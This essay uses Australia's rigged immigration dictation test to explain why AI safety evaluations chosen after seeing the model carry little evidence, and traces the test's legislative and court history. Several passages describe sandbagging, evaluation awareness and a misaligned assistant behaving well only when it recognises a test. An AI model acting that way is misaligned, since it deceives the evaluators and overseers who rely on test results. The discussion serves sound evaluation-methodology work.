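# Australia's dictation test and AI evaluations chosen after seeing the system under test

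## What a test result can show when the examiner chooses the questions

Australian immigration law included a dictation test from 1901 to 1958. Under the *Immigration Restriction Act 1901*, an officer could ask an arriving person to write out fifty words read aloud in a European language of the officer's choosing, and the law barred anyone who failed. The department in charge told officers to use a language the person could not write, most plainly in a 1927 circular now in the National Archives of Australia. Almost everyone who took the test failed.

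The law aimed to limit non-white and particularly Asian immigration, according to the National Archives of Australia's *The Immigration Restriction Act 1901*. The test was almost useless as a measure of anyone's education, because the officer could arrange the result before dictating a word. The same problem can arise whenever someone picks the questions after seeing who has to answer them. People who test AI models often do this, sometimes for good reasons, and it takes some care to say when their results are still informative.

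The candidate here is the person or AI system under test. The examiner is whoever decides what the test contains, even if someone else administers it. The selection rule is the written or unwritten rule the examiner uses to choose the content. In a fixed test, the examiner chooses the content before knowing anything about the candidate, while in a tailored test the content depends on what the examiner knows about the candidate.

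The analogy between Australian customs officers and AI testers has limits. The officers wanted people to fail, and each fail harmed the person who sat the test, whereas a company that tests its own AI model usually hopes for a pass, and a mistaken pass harms other people. An AI model may also recognise that it is probably being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently as a result, but recognising the test would have done little to help a traveller given a dictation in an unknown language. The arithmetic of how much a result can show when the examiner chooses the questions is the same in both cases.

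### AI evaluations

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks that someone presents to a model, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of nine countries and the European Union. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions, open requests or long simulated jobs. A person, a program or another AI model grades the answers.

Many evaluations only compare models with each other. Others are gates, where the result decides whether the candidate gets in, goes on sale or may continue. A gate needs a pass mark, the score or finding that separates a pass from a fail. AI companies often call this a threshold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help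 in developing biological weapons. A high score on a test of a dangerous skill is a bad result, so "pass" here means the result that lets the candidate through, whatever the score.

The weapons tests were capability tests, which measure what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". On this account, a model that completes a difficult task has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the skill, have received a clumsy prompt, or have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The dictation test was also a capability test, at least in form.

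A test of behaviour measures a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do when it could do several things. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measures several propensities, including risk aversion, separately from ability. For its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put models to work as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and checked whether they sabotaged safety research. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) treats safety evaluations in general as tests of behaviour. It acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that somebody built.

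### The evidence ratio

The evidence ratio measures how much a result should change anyone's opinion about whether a candidate has a given property. It is the probability of the result if the candidate has the property, divided by the probability of the same result if the candidate lacks it. Statisticians call it the likelihood ratio or Bayes factor, and *Phantom Evidence* (2026) recounts that the statistician I. J. Good called its logarithm the weight of evidence. Multiplying the odds before the test by the ratio gives the odds after it, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

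Suppose that half of all arrivals can write English and that everyone sits the same English dictation. Of those who can write English, 95% pass, as do 2% of those who cannot. A fail then has an evidence ratio of 5% divided by 98%, or about 0.05, and lowers the chance that a person can write English from 50% to about 5%. A pass has a ratio of 47.5 and raises the chance to about 98%, so the dictation is a good test of written English.

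Now suppose the examiner looks at each arrival first and picks a language that the person probably cannot write. The examiner occasionally guesses wrong, so 1% of the people who can write English pass, and none of the others do. (These figures are invented, but 1% is plausible, since the National Archives of Australia gives six passes in 554 tests between 1904 and 1909.) People who can write English now fail 99% of the time and the others fail 100% of the time, so a fail lowers the chance that the person can write English only from 50% to 49.7%.

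The paperwork could look much the same in both cases, with fifty words, a blank or garbled page, and a fail. Someone who saw only the word "fail" and assumed a fixed English test would conclude that the person almost certainly could not write English. That would be badly wrong, and nothing on the page would reveal the mistake. The ratio depends on the whole procedure, including the selection rule. Similarly, Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the rate at which a model produces harmful answers also depends on how testers ask questions and score the answers, so changing either changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

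Percentages this clean exist only in textbook examples. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. For each piece of evidence, they asked whether it was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They graded the evidence in words because the probabilities were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. That seems the right choice, and the question is useful even without numbers.

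### Empty fails and empty passes

Officers giving the dictation test could choose a language the applicant would fail in. Someone evaluating an AI system can do the reverse and choose a safety test the system will pass. Suppose 100% of safe systems and 99% of unsafe ones would pass a test chosen this way. A pass then has an evidence ratio of 1.01, so it raises belief that the system is safe from 50% to only 50.3%.

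A figure like 99% is easy to reach even if no single test is absurd. Suppose 90% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones pass a sound test. If the test was chosen in advance, a pass has a ratio of 3 and raises belief in safety from 50% to 75%. Now suppose a company runs ten such tests, all independent, and publishes one that its model passed. An unsafe model will pass at least one of the ten about 97% of the time, and a safe model almost always will, so the published pass has a ratio of only about 1.03.

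Each case in the table starts from a 50% probability that the candidate has the property (written English in the dictations, safety in the last row).

| Test | Pass rate with the property | Pass rate without it | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed English dictation | 95% | 2% | 97.9% | 4.9% |
| Dictation picked to exclude | 1% | 0% | 100% | 49.7% |
| Safety test picked to let through | 100% | 99% | 50.3% | 0% |

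When an examiner chooses content to produce fails, a fail is almost no evidence of whether someone knows English, but a pass can still be informative. The reverse is true when the examiner chooses content to produce passes. If nearly everyone fails, the fail rates for people with and without English are both close to 100%, so their ratio is close to 1. Both pass rates are tiny, but one can still be many times the other. The 100% in the second row assumes that no one without English ever passes. If one in a thousand did, a pass would have a ratio of 10 and would raise belief that the person knows English from 50% to 91%.

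If a test is built to make a system look safe, a clean result therefore deserves very little weight, though an unsafe-looking one still deserves attention. The blogger nostalgebraist raised this worry about Anthropic's safety report on Claude 4 Opus in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. If the model were deceptive and misaligned, nostalgebraist asked, "wouldn't you have observed the same things you're reporting here?" nostalgebraist strongly doubted that the model was deceptive, but the report contributed very little to that doubt.

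A pass can also be uninformative because of how the candidate behaves, even if the examiner has not tailored the test. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues start from even odds that an AI coding assistant is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers would not want. They suppose that a misaligned assistant writes insecure code on 1% of tasks, at random. If the assistant writes no insecure code in 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. They present this as the naive calculation. A misaligned assistant that could tell tests from real work and wanted to pass would behave well in all 1,000, so the odds would stay even.

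Fixing a test in advance protects against a biased selection rule, but the test may still have too few questions to detect rare harms. Kaur compares a model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts with one that does so once in two thousand. A clean run on a benchmark of 520 prompts is only 1.3 times as likely from the safer model, so it would raise a 50% belief that the tested model is the safer one to just 56%.

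### Relevance

The evidence ratio shows whether a result separates candidates who have some property from candidates who lack it. It doesn't show relevance, which is how closely that property matches what the decision is supposed to depend on. A test can have an excellent ratio for a property that is irrelevant to the decision.

A pass on the fixed English dictation has a likelihood ratio of 47.5 for whether someone can write English. The 1901 Act also barred people likely to need public support, and an official might have used the dictation to judge that. If people who cannot write English are just as likely to support themselves as people who can, the same pass has a ratio of 1 for whether someone will need support, and repeating the dictation ten times would not change that.

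Testers usually discuss relevance as "validity". The NAAIMES guide distinguishes construct validity, whether an evaluation measures the concept it is meant to measure, from external validity, whether test results hold in real conditions. Both were at issue when Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's argument. They found that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top-human-level stealth on the tasks the company had designed, but only weakly supported the more important claim that the model lacked such stealth in actual use.

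Models can behave either better or worse in tests than in use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use, where the models met warnings, restrictions or obstacles in the middle of a long task. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose improved the results substantially when the stated purpose was correct and worsened them substantially when it was wrong. Using those evaluations to decide which models to release could have held back models that behaved better in practice, a less dangerous mistake than releasing models that behave worse in practice than in tests.

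### Four reasons to look at the candidate first

An examiner who wants to exclude a candidate can study it, predict which questions it will fail, and ask those, as the Australian officers did. An examiner who wants to let the candidate through can use the same knowledge to ask questions it will pass. In either case, when the examiner gets the expected result, we learn more about the examiner than about the candidate.

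A tester who wants to find faults works differently from the officer, although the two methods can look similar from outside. In red teaming, testers attack an AI model to make it misbehave, watch how it responds and press where it seems weak. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists a similar practice, adversarial auditing, alongside static evaluations and monitoring. Tailoring the attacks to the model can make a pass stronger evidence of safety. In an illustration from Kaur, a campaign of attacks draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign that finds nothing is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one, so a 50% belief that the model is safe rises to 90%. But if the attackers can also break 90% of acceptable models, neither outcome helps to tell the two kinds apart, so a high success rate for the attackers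 doesn't prove that the test is good. To learn how often a campaign catches unsafe models, testers need a known-fault model, which has been given the fault deliberately. Kaur complains that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

When a red-teaming campaign breaks every model it tests, a failure is no evidence that this model is worse than an acceptable one, but it is strong evidence that the model can produce the harmful output. If false alarms occur once in a hundred cases, a confirmed failure has a likelihood ratio of about 100 for that narrower claim. Whether a failure counts as evidence depends on what someone wants to conclude from it, and people who argue about red teaming often have different conclusions in mind.

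The remaining reason is to measure the candidate precisely. Questions that are far too easy or far too hard waste time, so the examiner picks ones whose outcome is uncertain. The officers did nearly the opposite. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) took the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and used a statistical method to place the questions and the models on one scale. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions chosen to suit the model could replace the full set, which cut the cost by 97 to 99%.

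Precise measurement can also involve adjusting the prompts, since a prompt that suits one model may confuse another. But an examiner could keep adjusting until the score looks right. NAAIMES advises splitting the questions into separate sets: a handful for exploring, typically 70 to 80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20 to 30% for the final score. Evaluators should not look at the final set until they have finished tuning. The network also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators agree on their experiments before they start work with the model. It asks them to record each change, why they made it and how it affected the results, so that an outsider can judge whether the final version was a fair test.

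## How Australia's dictation test worked, 1901 to 1958

Australia adapted its dictation test from the immigration laws of other British colonies. Most of those laws let the applicant choose the language, but the federal government gave that choice to its own officers.

### The colonial tests

In the late nineteenth century the Australian colonies restricted Chinese immigration openly. From 1888 New South Wales charged each Chinese arrival £100 and let a ship bring only one for every 300 tons of its size. In 1896 the colonial premiers agreed to extend these laws to "all coloured races", and several colonies passed bills to do so, but the British government refused to approve them (Michael Williams, *Avoid Stigmatising Them by Name*, 2020).

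Joseph Chamberlain, the British Colonial Secretary, explained the refusal to the premiers in London in 1897. He sympathised with their wish to keep Asian immigrants out. But Britain ruled some 300 million people in India and wanted good relations with Japan, and he thought a law that named races would insult both. He recommended the method of Natal, a British colony in southern Africa that used a writing test to keep out Indians. He said the Natal law managed to "avoid stigmatising them by name as unfit for civilised life". According to *Responsible government in the Dominions*, Chamberlain wrote to the Australian colonies in October 1897 that the Japanese minister, Kato, would be content with exclusion by a language test.

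George Reid, the premier of New South Wales, disliked the idea and told Chamberlain, "We cannot veil the issue in that way." But he went home and put a Natal-style law through his parliament because he could not get approval for anything more direct.

Under the Natal law, an officer could ask any arrival to write out and sign an application in a European language, following a form printed in the law. The applicant apparently chose the language, and someone who wrote no European language could memorise how to write out the form. New South Wales and Tasmania adopted much the same test in 1898, but their governments could change the form. New Zealand followed in 1899 and let anyone unhappy with the officer's decision appeal to a magistrate. Western Australia's 1897 law instead required the test to be in English and let officers choose the passage, which was fifty words from a British author.

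Williams reports that by early 1899, officials in Sydney had used these tests to turn away at least eight Austrians and three Syrians, while four Italians and many more Austrians had passed. The tests were still discriminatory, since officials decided who had to sit them. Western Australia advertised that it would use its test "mainly to the exclusion of Asiatics and Africans", although such tests were meant to avoid naming any group.

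### From "English" to "an European language"

The colonies federated in January 1901, and Edmund Barton, the first prime minister, introduced an immigration bill that June. The original bill let an officer ask an arriving person to write fifty words "in the English language dictated by the officer". As in Western Australia, the officer could vary the passage but not the language, so someone who wrote good English could expect to pass.

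European governments saw a problem with this because most of their citizens did not write English. In a letter of August 1901, the French consul general warned Barton that the bill could cause "justifiable complaints" (National Archives of Australia, *Concern over proposed dictation test*, 1901).

Chris Watson, the leader of the Labor Party, objected for a different reason. He wanted the law to state its purpose openly, and moved to ban any "aboriginal native of Asia, Africa, or of the islands thereof". Barton replied on 26 September, in a debate preserved in Historic Hansard's *House of Representatives* (1901), an online edition of the parliamentary record. He shared Watson's aim but argued that Britain might veto or delay an openly racial law, and that such a law would embarrass Britain in India and Japan. He thought a language test would keep out almost as many people without those problems,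 and that Parliament could tighten it later.

Barton's evidence that such tests worked was weaker than he made it sound. He said that 525 non-European immigrants had arrived in Western Australia since the start of 1898 and 896 had left. John Kirwan, a member from the Western Australian goldfields, asked what the departures had to do with the law. Barton conceded that they had nothing to do with it, except that such laws perhaps made the country less pleasant for the people they targeted.

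Reid, who now led the opposition, called the language test hypocritical, so Barton read out what Reid had said in 1897 when defending his own. Reid had said that British ministers had a say in approving colonial bills, but "they have nothing to do with our administration of an Act". A language test was attractive because Britain would approve a law that treated everyone alike on paper, and Australian officials could then apply it to whomever they liked.

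The House rejected Watson's amendment but replaced "English" a few days later, on 1 October. Historic Hansard's *House of Representatives* (1901) for that day shows that members disagreed about what the new wording meant. Sir Malcolm McEacharn, the member for Melbourne, moved to change "the English language" to "an European language". He wanted to reassure Europeans that they could still come, and he supposed that each immigrant would choose the language. H. B. Higgins pointed out that the words let the officer choose any European language he thought fit.

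Barton confirmed that he wanted the officer to choose the language. He assured the House that he would never have a Swede tested in Italian, which he called "unfair". But this assurance covered only the immigrants Australia wanted. He said the government meant to make the exclusion of others "as perfect as possible".

Several members foresaw that officers could choose a test to make a particular person fail. King O'Malley asked whether officers would make black Americans write fifty words in Irish, and Swiss immigrants fifty words in Bulgarian. Sir William McMillan said the government would hold in reserve the power to set even Europeans a test "which we honestly know they cannot carry out". G. B. Edwards suggested, not entirely seriously, that officers examine people on the first three books of Euclid's geometry, which would let the prime minister admit or exclude anyone he liked without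 offending any nation. William Spence supported using the test this way, and said it might be desirable to choose "the ugliest of all the languages" for a person the minister wanted to keep out.

The government had one good argument for giving officers some discretion. If a test uses a published form, people can memorise it, and Barton feared they would "come in hordes to defeat the test". The senator who introduced the bill in the Senate in November also argued that an applicant could learn just enough of a language to copy out the form without understanding a word (Historic Hansard, 1901).

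That is a reason to let the officer choose the passage, but not the language. Sir Edward Braddon, a former premier of Tasmania, proposed that the immigrant name a European language and the officer pick the fifty words. Barton refused, replying that the people the Act was meant to exclude could not have written the passage in any European language. If he was right, Braddon's proposal would still have kept them out. Spence had given a more convincing reason earlier in the debate, when he said that Chinese, Zulu and Japanese people who had learned English would get in if immigrants could choose the language.

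The House also replaced "dictated by the officer" with "directed by the officer" that day, because a customs officer might not be able to read out a foreign language himself. Watson asked whether this meant the minister would decide in practice, and Barton said it did. Any officer who exceeded his instructions would risk his job. So although the customs officer usually gave the test, the minister and his department were largely the examiners.

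The senator speaking for the government openly told the Senate that the officer would choose the person, the language and the passage. He accepted that highly educated Indians and Japanese would pass, and said the government did not want to exclude them, since its targets were labourers, artisans and tradesmen. When another senator remarked that an officer could make the test prohibitive, the government's senator replied, "He may." Gregor McGregor, a Labor senator who wanted open racial exclusion, said that the law would be useless if officials applied it honestly and "gross chicanery" if they did not.

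The final wording of the *Immigration Restriction Act 1901* required a dictated passage of fifty words "in an European language directed by the officer". The table shows how control of the two choices shifted among the applicant, the law and the officer.

| Law or bill | Who chose the language | Who chose the text |
|---|---|---|
| Natal, 1897 | The applicant, from European languages | The law, in a published form |
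| Western Australia, 1897 | The law (English) | The officer, from a British author |
| New South Wales, 1898 | The applicant, from European languages | The government, in a published form |
| Federal bill, June 1901 | The law (English) | The officer |
| Federal Act, December 1901 | The officer, from European languages | The officer |

The law's wording allowed the British government to deny that it slighted Indians. In October 1901 Walite Shah and ten other Indian residents of Victoria wrote to Chamberlain asking how an Indian differed from any other member of the British nation. He replied, in words Williams quotes, that the new law "does not appear to cast any reflection upon any class" of the king's subjects.

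The test offended Japan. Japanese representatives had told the Australian government that they could accept a test in English, which put all foreigners in the same position, but that a test in any European language ranked Japanese people below Europeans. They asked the government to add the words "or Japanese", and Barton refused. In 1905 Parliament tried to lessen the offence by changing the phrase to "any prescribed language". But a regulation naming the languages would need Parliament's approval, and until one took effect officers could keep using any European language. In 1927 the department was still telling officers that it had not prescribed any languages.

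### What the officers did

The department's instructions from January 1906 and 1927 survive in full. The Department of External Affairs issued the earlier set to customs officers and police, and the National Archives of Australia has transcribed it.

An officer first decided whom to test. The department told him to examine all the passengers at a ship's first Australian port and to test every "coloured" person who had neither an exemption nor papers allowing them to land. He was to admit Europeans in good health, even if they had no money. A European who could not read or write would therefore usually land without being tested.

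According to the 1906 notes, the department intended the test to be "an absolute bar to admission", so the officer then had to find out whether the person could write English. If he thought the person could, he had to give the test in another European language, "one with which the immigrant is not acquainted". The department normally supplied the passages.

Once he had a passage, the officer gave the person paper and a pen or pencil. If necessary, an interpreter explained the task and what would happen if the person failed. Under the 1927 circular, also transcribed by the National Archives of Australia, the officer had to read the whole passage through once, then again slowly, a few words at a time. He had to finish even if the person wrote nothing. If no officer at the port could read the language properly, someone else could read the passage if authorised in writing.

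The procedure was detailed, even though nobody was supposed to pass the test, because courts had overturned convictions where officers had stopped short of fifty words or had not explained the task. The 1927 circular therefore asked officers to proceed so that a person who was literate and knew the language would have "a reasonable opportunity to write the passage out". This was fair to such a person, but the officer had chosen the language because the person being tested did not know it.

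People could still beat the test by hiding their knowledge of a language. The 1927 circular discusses someone who says he cannot write the chosen language but begins to write it rather well when the dictation starts. The government's lawyers said the officer could not break off before the fifty words were up and start again in another language, because he had to finish any test he had begun. The department concluded that officers should find out more beforehand, and told them to take "every possible precaution" in doubtful cases.

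Under the 1906 notes, officers could arrest and retest someone who sat the test at one port and then landed at another. From 1932 the law allowed any number of tests during a person's first five years in the country. An officer who had misjudged which languages a person knew could then let him finish the test, as the lawyers required, and test him again in a different language.

McMillan's warning about Europeans also came true. Isaac Isaacs had told the House in 1901 that he could imagine no circumstances in which officers would use the test against them. In the 1930s officers gave it to the Czech writer Egon Kisch and to Mabel Freer, a British woman, and both cases became public scandals.

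### People who did not have to write anything

Many non-European people entered Australia without sitting the test, and the 1906 notes set out how. Japanese, Indian and Hong Kong Chinese travellers with passports from their governments could land untested, but had to ask for a certificate of exemption to stay more than a year. Officers could also give these certificates to other visitors, normally for up to four months and preferably against a cash deposit or bond. If a visitor stayed too long, the minister could deport them without going to court.

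Non-European residents who wanted to travel abroad needed a certificate exempting them from the dictation test when they came back. An applicant had to be of good character and to have lived in Australia for five years in total. The certificate carried photographs of the holder's full face and profile and an impression of the left hand. It was usually valid for up to three years. The department told officers to refuse certificates to people of notoriously bad character, such as keepers of gambling places and opium dens.

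Officials made these decisions using criteria such as race, length of stay, character, past residence and the wishes of foreign governments, not the ability to write. They applied those criteria before giving anyone a dictation. A merchant with a passport and a returning market gardener with a certificate could both land, whatever their education, while a well-educated traveller without papers could face a dictation in a language he had never studied.

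Officers sometimes gave the test after deciding what would happen to the person. A non-European sailor whose contract had ended could leave his ship in an Australian port if someone gave security that he would soon depart. The 1906 notes told officers to let him off the ship and then give him the dictation test, "so as to bring the persons within the operation of the Act". Everyone involved had already agreed that he would leave soon, but the officer needed a recorded fail so that the law would apply to the sailor.

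The procedure for deporting people convicted of violent crimes was similar. The law allowed the minister to deport such a person if he was not a British subject and had failed the dictation test. Shortly before the prisoner's release, the police were to report on his conduct, his length of residence, his wife and children, whether this was his first offence and whether he was "coloured", so that the minister could judge the case on its merits. Someone might base a decision about deportation on these facts, and the test added only the legal power to carry it out.

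### What the pass figures can show

According to the National Archives of Australia, officers gave the test 805 times in 1902 and 1903, and 46 people passed (5.7%). Between 1904 and 1909 they gave it 554 times and six people passed (1.1%), and nobody passed after that.

Sources disagree about how many people passed the test and when the last one did. The archives' figures add up to 52 passes, but Williams, citing the government's annual returns as Barry York compiled them, counts 59. Williams's 2020 article puts the last pass no later than 1909, which agrees with the archives' statement that by 1927 nobody had passed for 18 years. But a library summary of Williams's *Australia's dictation test* (2021) dates the last "pass" to 1907 and says the person submitted a watercolour called "Advance Australia Fair". The year 1909 may only be the end of the period the official count covers, which someone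 later took for the date of the last pass. The annual returns should settle the question. On either date, nobody passed in the test's last half-century or so.

The low pass rate does not by itself prove that officials rigged the test, because the people who sat it were not a cross-section of arrivals. Officers did not usually test Europeans, and they let in many educated Asian travellers on passports. If only one in twenty of the remaining people could write English, about 5% would have passed an honest English dictation, which is close to the real figure for 1902 and 1903.

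Shipping companies also affected who arrived. From 1905 a ship's master, owners and agents were all liable for a £100 penalty for bringing in a prohibited immigrant, so companies had good reason to turn people away before they sailed, as Spence had predicted in 1901. The number of tests fell from about 400 a year in 1902 and 1903 to about 90 a year between 1904 and 1909, and screening by the companies could account for part of that fall. Its effect on the pass rate is hard to guess. If companies refused people who could not write, those who did arrive would have done better on an honest test. But companies may instead have refused anyone who looked likely to face the test, in which case the few who slipped through, such as stowaways and deserting sailors, might have done worse.

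The fall in the pass rate from 5.7% to 1.1% is too large to be due to chance, and it fits Williams's view that officials tightened the test after mid-1903. But a change in who was sailing could also explain some of it. The department's instructions are much better evidence of rigging than any pass rate.

The instructions also explain why decades went by without a pass. The department would not have needed to tell officers to switch languages unless some of the people they tested could write English, or seemed able to. Some of them would have passed a fair dictation in English. To keep track of its mistakes, the department required officers to report the details of any pass and attach the passage they had used.

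### Hard, unfair and fake tests

Williams complains that people often describe the dictation test as hard, or as unfair in the way officers gave it, when it was a fake. A hard test can still be genuine. Most people who had never studied English would have failed Western Australia's English passage, but a person who studied enough could pass it. A genuine test can also be given unfairly, as when colonial officials made Syrians sit it and let other people in without it. Even then, a Syrian who wrote a European language well had a reasonable chance of passing.

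After the change Williams describes, learning a language did not improve an applicant's chances the way studying for an ordinary exam would. If an applicant learned English, the officer was supposed to notice and choose another language for the test. If the applicant had also learned French, the officer could try Swedish or Greek.

Williams thinks the test became a fake some time after the Act became law. In his view it began as a "sufficient" bar, which tolerated some passes as the colonial tests had, and became an absolute one after June 1903. The 46 passes in the first two years support this view. So does Barton's claim in 1901 that the people he wanted to exclude could not write any European language, since a government that believed this would have seen little need for trickery. But Spence had already recommended the trick in Parliament, Barton had rejected every amendment that would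 have prevented it, and the Act allowed it from the first day. Perhaps ministers had not planned to use the power this way and found it convenient when too many people passed.

The change needed no new law, and the Act's words about a European language were the same in 1904 as in 1902. Williams says the phrase "absolute bar" appeared only in confidential instructions and cites a 1911 edition, but the 1906 notes already contain it. An outsider who had only the Act and the pass figures could easily have thought the test was genuine but hard.

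A few people passed the later test between 1903 and 1909, so Williams exaggerates slightly when he says that nobody could. He calls these passes accidental. Officers had probably guessed wrong about these people's languages, and the department responded by telling its officers to guess more carefully.

### The Estonian test and abolition

By the 1950s the procedure ran smoothly. *A deserter's fate* reconstructs one case from an immigration file. Yeung Cheuk, a 23-year-old second cook, left his ship in Sydney in early 1952. That March, an immigration officer filled in a form about him and answered yes to the question of whether he was considered an "undesirable type".

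Officers found Yeung Cheuk in May 1953, after a Chinese informant told them where he was. He admitted that he had no permission to leave his ship. Before they could deport him, the officers still had to make him a prohibited immigrant in law, which meant he had to fail a dictation test. They thought he might pass in English, so an officer who knew Estonian read him 51 words from a newspaper for Australia's Estonian community, while a Cantonese interpreter made sure he understood what he was supposed to do.

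The officer marked the paper "Made no attempt. Failed", and Yeung Cheuk signed it in English and Chinese. A court convicted him as a prohibited immigrant and sentenced him to six months in prison pending deportation. In July the authorities put him on a ship to Hong Kong. The shipping agents paid 12 shillings and sixpence a day for his keep in jail.

Almost nothing in the file depended on his score. The officers knew he had deserted, had marked him as undesirable fourteen months earlier, and intended to send him away. Because they suspected he could write English, the skill the original 1901 bill would have tested, they looked for another language. A later reader of the file could learn from the fail only that he could not take dictation in Estonian, which everyone had already assumed.

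The Migration Act 1958 abolished the dictation test and replaced it with entry permits. Officials could now keep a person out by refusing a permit, without giving a test first. The government continued to restrict non-European immigration this way until the early 1970s, though it gradually relaxed the restrictions.

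## What the courts checked in the dictation test and what they left alone

People who failed the dictation test could go to court, and some of them won. In five cases that reached Australia's High Court between 1905 and 1936, the judges carefully checked how the officer had given the test and whether he had the power to give it to that person at all, but they would not ask why he had picked the language.

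### The stowaways at Fremantle

In January 1905 customs officers at Fremantle, in Western Australia, found Chia Gee and three other Chinese men stowed away on a steamer. The men failed a dictation test and a magistrate sent them to prison, but a judge of the state's Supreme Court quashed the convictions because nobody had told the men, in a language they understood, what they had to do. The authorities immediately rearrested them and gave them another test. The men failed again, and a magistrate sentenced them to two months in prison.

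Before the High Court of Australia in *Chia Gee v. Martin* (1905), the men's lawyer, Le Mesurier, raised several objections, including that the Act conflicted with Magna Carta. He also objected that some people could not pass the test, citing the maxim *lex non cogit ad impossibilia* (the law does not compel anyone to do the impossible), and argued that immigrants were entitled to choose the language.

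Chief Justice Samuel Griffith called the objections "unsubstantial" and gave no separate answer to the one about impossibility. He held that the choice of language was the officer's, because under the wording of the Act the officer directed the language. The two judges who agreed with him had both sat in the Parliament that passed the Act. One of them, Edmund Barton, had told the House as prime minister that he wanted the officer to choose.

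The court saw nothing wrong with testing the men twice, so the mistake in the first test gained them a delay of less than five months. Griffith treated the offences as separate because the first convictions were for being in Australia on 13 January and the new ones were for being there on 2 June.

The passage seems to have been in English, since Le Mesurier complained that the interpreter had asked the men only for "fifty words in English". If so, the officers did not need an obscure language to fail the men, and the High Court decided who chooses the language in a case where the choice may not have affected the result. The fault in the first test may not have affected the result either, because if that passage was also in English, a man who could write it down could probably have followed instructions in English.

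Griffith was less comfortable with a companion case, in which Chow Quin and another man said they had lived in Western Australia before and were coming back. The Act then let people return if they could satisfy an officer that they were former residents. Griffith regretted that the two men had not asked for an adjournment to produce their evidence, and doubted that anyone had put the facts properly to the authorities. But he found the convictions "technically right" and upheld them.

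### James Minahan's second reading

James Minahan, the son of an Irish-Australian mother and a Chinese storekeeper, left Victoria for his father's village in China in 1882, when he was five. He came back in January 1908 with a birth certificate but spoke no English. In *Potter v. Minahan*, the historian Bagnall (2018) traced what happened next through the government's files. Hugh Mercer, a customs officer in Melbourne, suspected that the certificate belonged to someone else. He questioned Minahan through an interpreter, was not convinced, and gave him a dictation in English about cheap fuel for making steel.

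The dictation test was a poor way to find out who Minahan was. The real James Minahan would fail it after 26 years in a Chinese village, and so would an impostor from the same village. A fail therefore had an evidence ratio of about 1 for the question Mercer wanted to answer.

The magistrate who tried Minahan as a prohibited immigrant had better evidence. Seven men who had known the family in Victoria or China testified for Minahan. One of them, Ching Kay, had seen Minahan leave as a boy in 1882, had lived opposite him during visits to the village, and had recognised him on the ship when he returned. The magistrate believed the witnesses and dismissed the charge. The government appealed because it wanted a clear ruling on who counted as an immigrant.

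In *Potter v. Minahan* (1908), all five judges of the High Court of Australia found for Minahan, but they disagreed about why. Griffith, Barton and Richard O'Connor held that he was not an immigrant, because he had never given up his home in Australia and nobody can immigrate to his own home. Isaac Isaacs and H. B. Higgins thought he had made his home in China. Because Minahan had learned no English, Isaacs did not believe he had spent all his years there preparing to come back.

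Isaacs and Higgins nevertheless ruled for Minahan because of the way Mercer had given the test, and O'Connor agreed with them on that point. Mercer had told Minahan to listen to the passage once, and promised to read it again if Minahan said he could write it. Minahan said he could not, so Mercer stopped. The three judges held that dictating means reading words aloud for someone to write down, but Mercer had read the passage only for Minahan to hear. O'Connor added that even a defendant's admission could not excuse an officer from a step the Act required.

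Mercer would have learned nothing from the second reading, since Minahan could not understand or write English. Higgins conceded that Mercer's shortcut "may have been highly reasonable in itself", and Griffith was inclined to accept it. Barton left the point open, but said officers should give the test "strictly and to the letter" however certain they were that someone would fail. According to Bagnall, customs officers were instructed in a circular of April 1909 to note the judgments and follow the Act strictly.

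The judges knew that winning on this ground might not keep Minahan in the country. O'Connor thought it unlikely that the matter would end there, and Higgins expected that officers might still give the test properly. The ruling about immigrants helped Minahan much more, because an officer could correct a badly given dictation by giving another, but had no power to exclude someone who was not an immigrant, however many dictations that person failed.

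### Scottish Gaelic and Dutch

The Czech writer Egon Kisch arrived in Sydney in November 1934. H. V. Evatt, a High Court judge, ordered his release from the ship. Once he was ashore, a customs officer took him to a police station, where a constable read him seventy words of Scottish Gaelic as a dictation test. Kisch tried to write some of them and gave up. A magistrate sentenced him to six months' hard labour.

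The constable had spoken Gaelic as a child in northern Scotland. In the High Court of Australia's *The King against Wilson and Another; Ex parte Kisch* (1934), Justice George Rich wrote that he had "a very poor vocabulary and a fading recollection" of how people spoke it. This was a more serious fault than Mercer's, because a bad enough reader could make even a fluent Gaelic writer fail. Kisch's lawyer argued that anyone giving the test had to be competent in the language. The court never ruled on that, because four of the five judges quashed the conviction on the ground that Scottish Gaelic was not "an European language".

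Rich defined a European language as a standard form of speech that a European community recognises as its ordinary means of communication "for all the purposes of the social body". He thought Scottish Gaelic did not qualify because its speakers were a shrinking number of people in the remoter Highlands and western islands, most of whom also spoke English. Evatt cited the 1931 census, in which only 6,716 of Scotland's 4,588,000 people spoke Gaelic alone.

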